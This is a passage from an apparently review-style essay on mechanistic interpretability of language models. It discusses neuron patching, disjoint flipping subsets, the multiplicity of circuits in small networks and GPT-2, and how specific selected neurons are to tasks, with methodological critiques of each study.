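The small numbers seem to conflict with Shone and Dunlap's finding that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong. Patching may explain part of the difference, because it supplies a competing answer as well as weakening the correct one, and so needs fewer neurons than ablation. Yavuz's models are also small, and many of their margins were narrow.

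In 3 of the 10 flipped chains in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma, at least two subsets with no neurons in common each flip the answer. Naming only one of them would leave out another that is also sufficient. Yavuz identified these alternatives from the margin and did not check that each one changes the generated text. For the *Lion King* chain in Qwen, Yavuz did check four subsets of four neurons. All four produced "Simba" and contained the same two neurons.

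Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen and calls the analysis exploratory.

Arithmetic alone would produce some such relation. If every neuron lowered the margin and the effects added, two disjoint subsets could each have an effect greater than m₀ only if the whole group's effect exceeded 2m₀. A larger margin makes this harder, as in the example with four neurons. The result therefore doesn't show that confident answers depend on a more unified mechanism.

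Simple addition of effects can't explain all the alternatives, though. In Llama and Gemma, the median effect of the whole group was less than 2m₀, yet seven chains in each model had disjoint flipping subsets. So in at least two chains per model, two disjoint subsets each moved the margin past zero, while the whole group moved it by less than 2m₀. This is probably because the subsets partly duplicate each other's effects.

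The data on additivity fit this explanation. On average, a subset's effect was only about 80% of the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs showed a clear interaction, but the test for pairs was insensitive. Yavuz counted an interaction only if it was at least three times the measurement noise. In one model the noise reached 0.5 logits, so many overlaps smaller than 1.5 logits could have gone unnoticed.

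Finding no disjoint alternative to a group doesn't show that the group is unique, because Yavuz searched only among the 12 selected neurons. The rest of the model may contain others that would work.

### Rephrasings and other chains

The effects of the subsets carried over well to other phrasings of the same question, with median rank correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. This is weaker evidence than 4,095 matching measurements would suggest. When effects add, 12 numbers determine all the subset effects. If neuron i has the effect a_i on one phrasing and b_i on another, the ordinary correlation across all subsets is

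Σ a_i b_i / √(Σ a_i² · Σ b_i²)

Suppose six neurons have an effect of 1 on the first phrasing and the other six have an effect of 2, and the effects are swapped on the second phrasing. The formula still gives a correlation of 24/30 = 0.8, because larger subsets have larger effects on both phrasings. A correlation of 0.98 is still high, but comparing the 12 single-neuron effects would have been a more demanding test.

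In a more informative test, Yavuz patched the neurons selected for one chain in another chain, using activations from that second chain's own first step. The median Δ/m₀ was 0.18 in Qwen, 0.09 in Llama and 0.11 in Gemma, compared with at least 1.5 on the original chains. Unlike the neurons in the capital study, these neurons mainly affect the question Yavuz chose them for.

All of this is pilot work. The models had at most about 1.7 billion parameters, each contributed at most 11 chains, and each question had only one random group as a control. No random group flipped an answer in 32 attempts, but even if the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Yavuz also revised several definitions and lists the changes. For example, the original threshold for the capital study was half of the intact margin, which no subset reached.

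### Many circuits for one behaviour

Other researchers have found alternatives on a much larger scale. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive or. They ran every possible circuit (a selection of the network's neurons and connections) on its own, and 85 circuits got every validation example right.

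They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, which gives over 45,000 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

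Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of working circuits, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling after four gates. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. A circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a second circuit, so many of the 85 may be slight variations of each other. Yavuz's subsets are fewer, but because they are disjoint, none is just another with extra neurons added. Running a circuit alone also tests only whether it is sufficient.

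According to Méloux and colleagues, this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know how the model reached an answer, because a circuit that omits a working alternative describes only part of what happened. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this because, as they point out, one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

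Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives in GPT-2 using the sentences about Mary and John. They selected connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, not neurons. They wanted sets that perform the task with every other connection set to zero, and whose removal ruins the model's performance. After finding one such set R, they searched for another by minimising

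L = L_fidelity + λ_s · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_o · L_overlap(R)

The first three terms reward a small set that meets these requirements, and the last penalises connections already in R. The search found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across the two. Twenty sets found this way had 11 connections in common.

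Chen and colleagues argue that these are separate mechanisms for the task, all active in the intact model, unlike the backups seen in self-repair, which become active only after damage. Their completeness results count against the simplest version of this claim. When they removed the first set, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections were still in place. If the second set were an independent mechanism, the model should have continued to work. Either the 96 connections the two sets share are essential, or the thousands of other connections that remained interfered with the second set.

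The search may also create some of the alternatives. Adjusting tens of thousands of switches until a subnetwork performs a task is a form of training, and it could build a solution that the intact model never uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Running the same search on a randomised GPT-2 would show how much of the result comes from the search.

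How much the circuits differ also depends on the standard of success. Most of these searches required only that the right name be more probable than the wrong one. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared this standard with a stricter one, which required circuits to match the full model's probabilities for every word. The stricter standard raised the smallest overlap between any two circuits from 6% to 34%. Some of the variety therefore exists because many subnetworks can meet the easier standard.

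They also found a set of three connections that produced the right name 86.7% of the time. These run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is odd because the connections form a single path, so removing two should do no more harm than removing one.

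The result only partly supports the claim that nothing is indispensable, because the three connections are hard to replace together, even though no single one is essential. When Chen and colleagues banned all three, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It succeeded only after they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names.

### Effects on one target and not another

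Even if a group isn't unique, it may still be specific, meaning that it affects the prediction it is supposed to explain without affecting similar predictions. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, tested this within a single input. They trained an 8-layer transformer that correctly solved 97.5% of new Sudoku puzzles.

They looked for neurons that detect a "naked single", a cell where only one digit is still possible. For each cell and each neuron in the final MLP block, they calculated

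gap = average activation when the cell has one possible digit − highest average activation for any other number of possible digits

A cut-off of 3 left 91 neurons. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one such neuron and 10 had two.

The causal test used 1,000 boards that each had two naked singles. The target cell was the one the model was about to fill. Replacing the activations of the neurons for that cell with their averages lowered the logit of its correct digit by 11.4 and the digit's probability by 0.59. The logit for the other cell rose by 0.66.

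This is a much stricter control than a set of random neurons. Both predictions come from the same board and the same run of the model, and both are correct moves of the same type. Neurons that merely helped the model play Sudoku would have affected both predictions. The test is also independent of the selection, because Kniazev and Fijalkow chose the neurons by their activations, not by their effect on the output.

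Each neuron promotes all nine digits for its cell almost equally. These neurons therefore help to explain why the model fills this cell next, but they explain little about why it writes a 7 there. The reason for the 7 lies in earlier layers, since the correct digit already ranked first among the nine in 98.8% of cases before the final MLP block. Such a clear separation between choosing the cell and choosing the digit may be easier to find in a small model trained on one kind of puzzle than in a general language model.

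Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested whether the neurons selected for one task are specific to that task. They used six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they selected the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive attribution scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then patched those neurons while the model performed a different task.

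The replacement values came from a version of the second task with a different correct answer. For example, neurons selected for subject-verb agreement might be set to their activations on "86 + 16" while the model computed "86 + 15". If the model used those neurons for addition, the replacement should push its answer towards the sum of 86 and 16.

Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain, but by only 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

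| Domain of the selected neurons | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The control groups here are neurons that matter for some other task, which makes this a much stricter test than a comparison with random neurons. The average of 25.9 slightly overstates the result, because formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and so accounts for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be 19.1. Many of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as adding two numbers in digits and adding two numbers in words. For social reasoning, the difference between domains was not statistically significant.

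Patching can't detect reliance on nearly constant activations like those in Yavuz's capital study, so it could have missed one kind of overlap. But Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. Zeroing the language neurons lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 points on tasks in other domains, so the neurons are specific by this measure too. The same-domain effect was less than half as large as with patching, because patching also promotes a wrong answer.

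The contrast between domains weakened as they selected more neurons in the same model:

| Share of positively scored neurons selected | Fall in the same domain | Fall in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points | 2.6 |

A larger group always had a larger effect on its own domain, so a researcher who looked only at that column would keep adding neurons. But going from 0.05% to 5% roughly tripled the effect within the domain while multiplying the effect on other domains by 14. Even the smallest of these groups contains hundreds of neurons and is specific only to a broad type of task. Yavuz's groups of 12, by contrast, had little effect on other questions of the same type.
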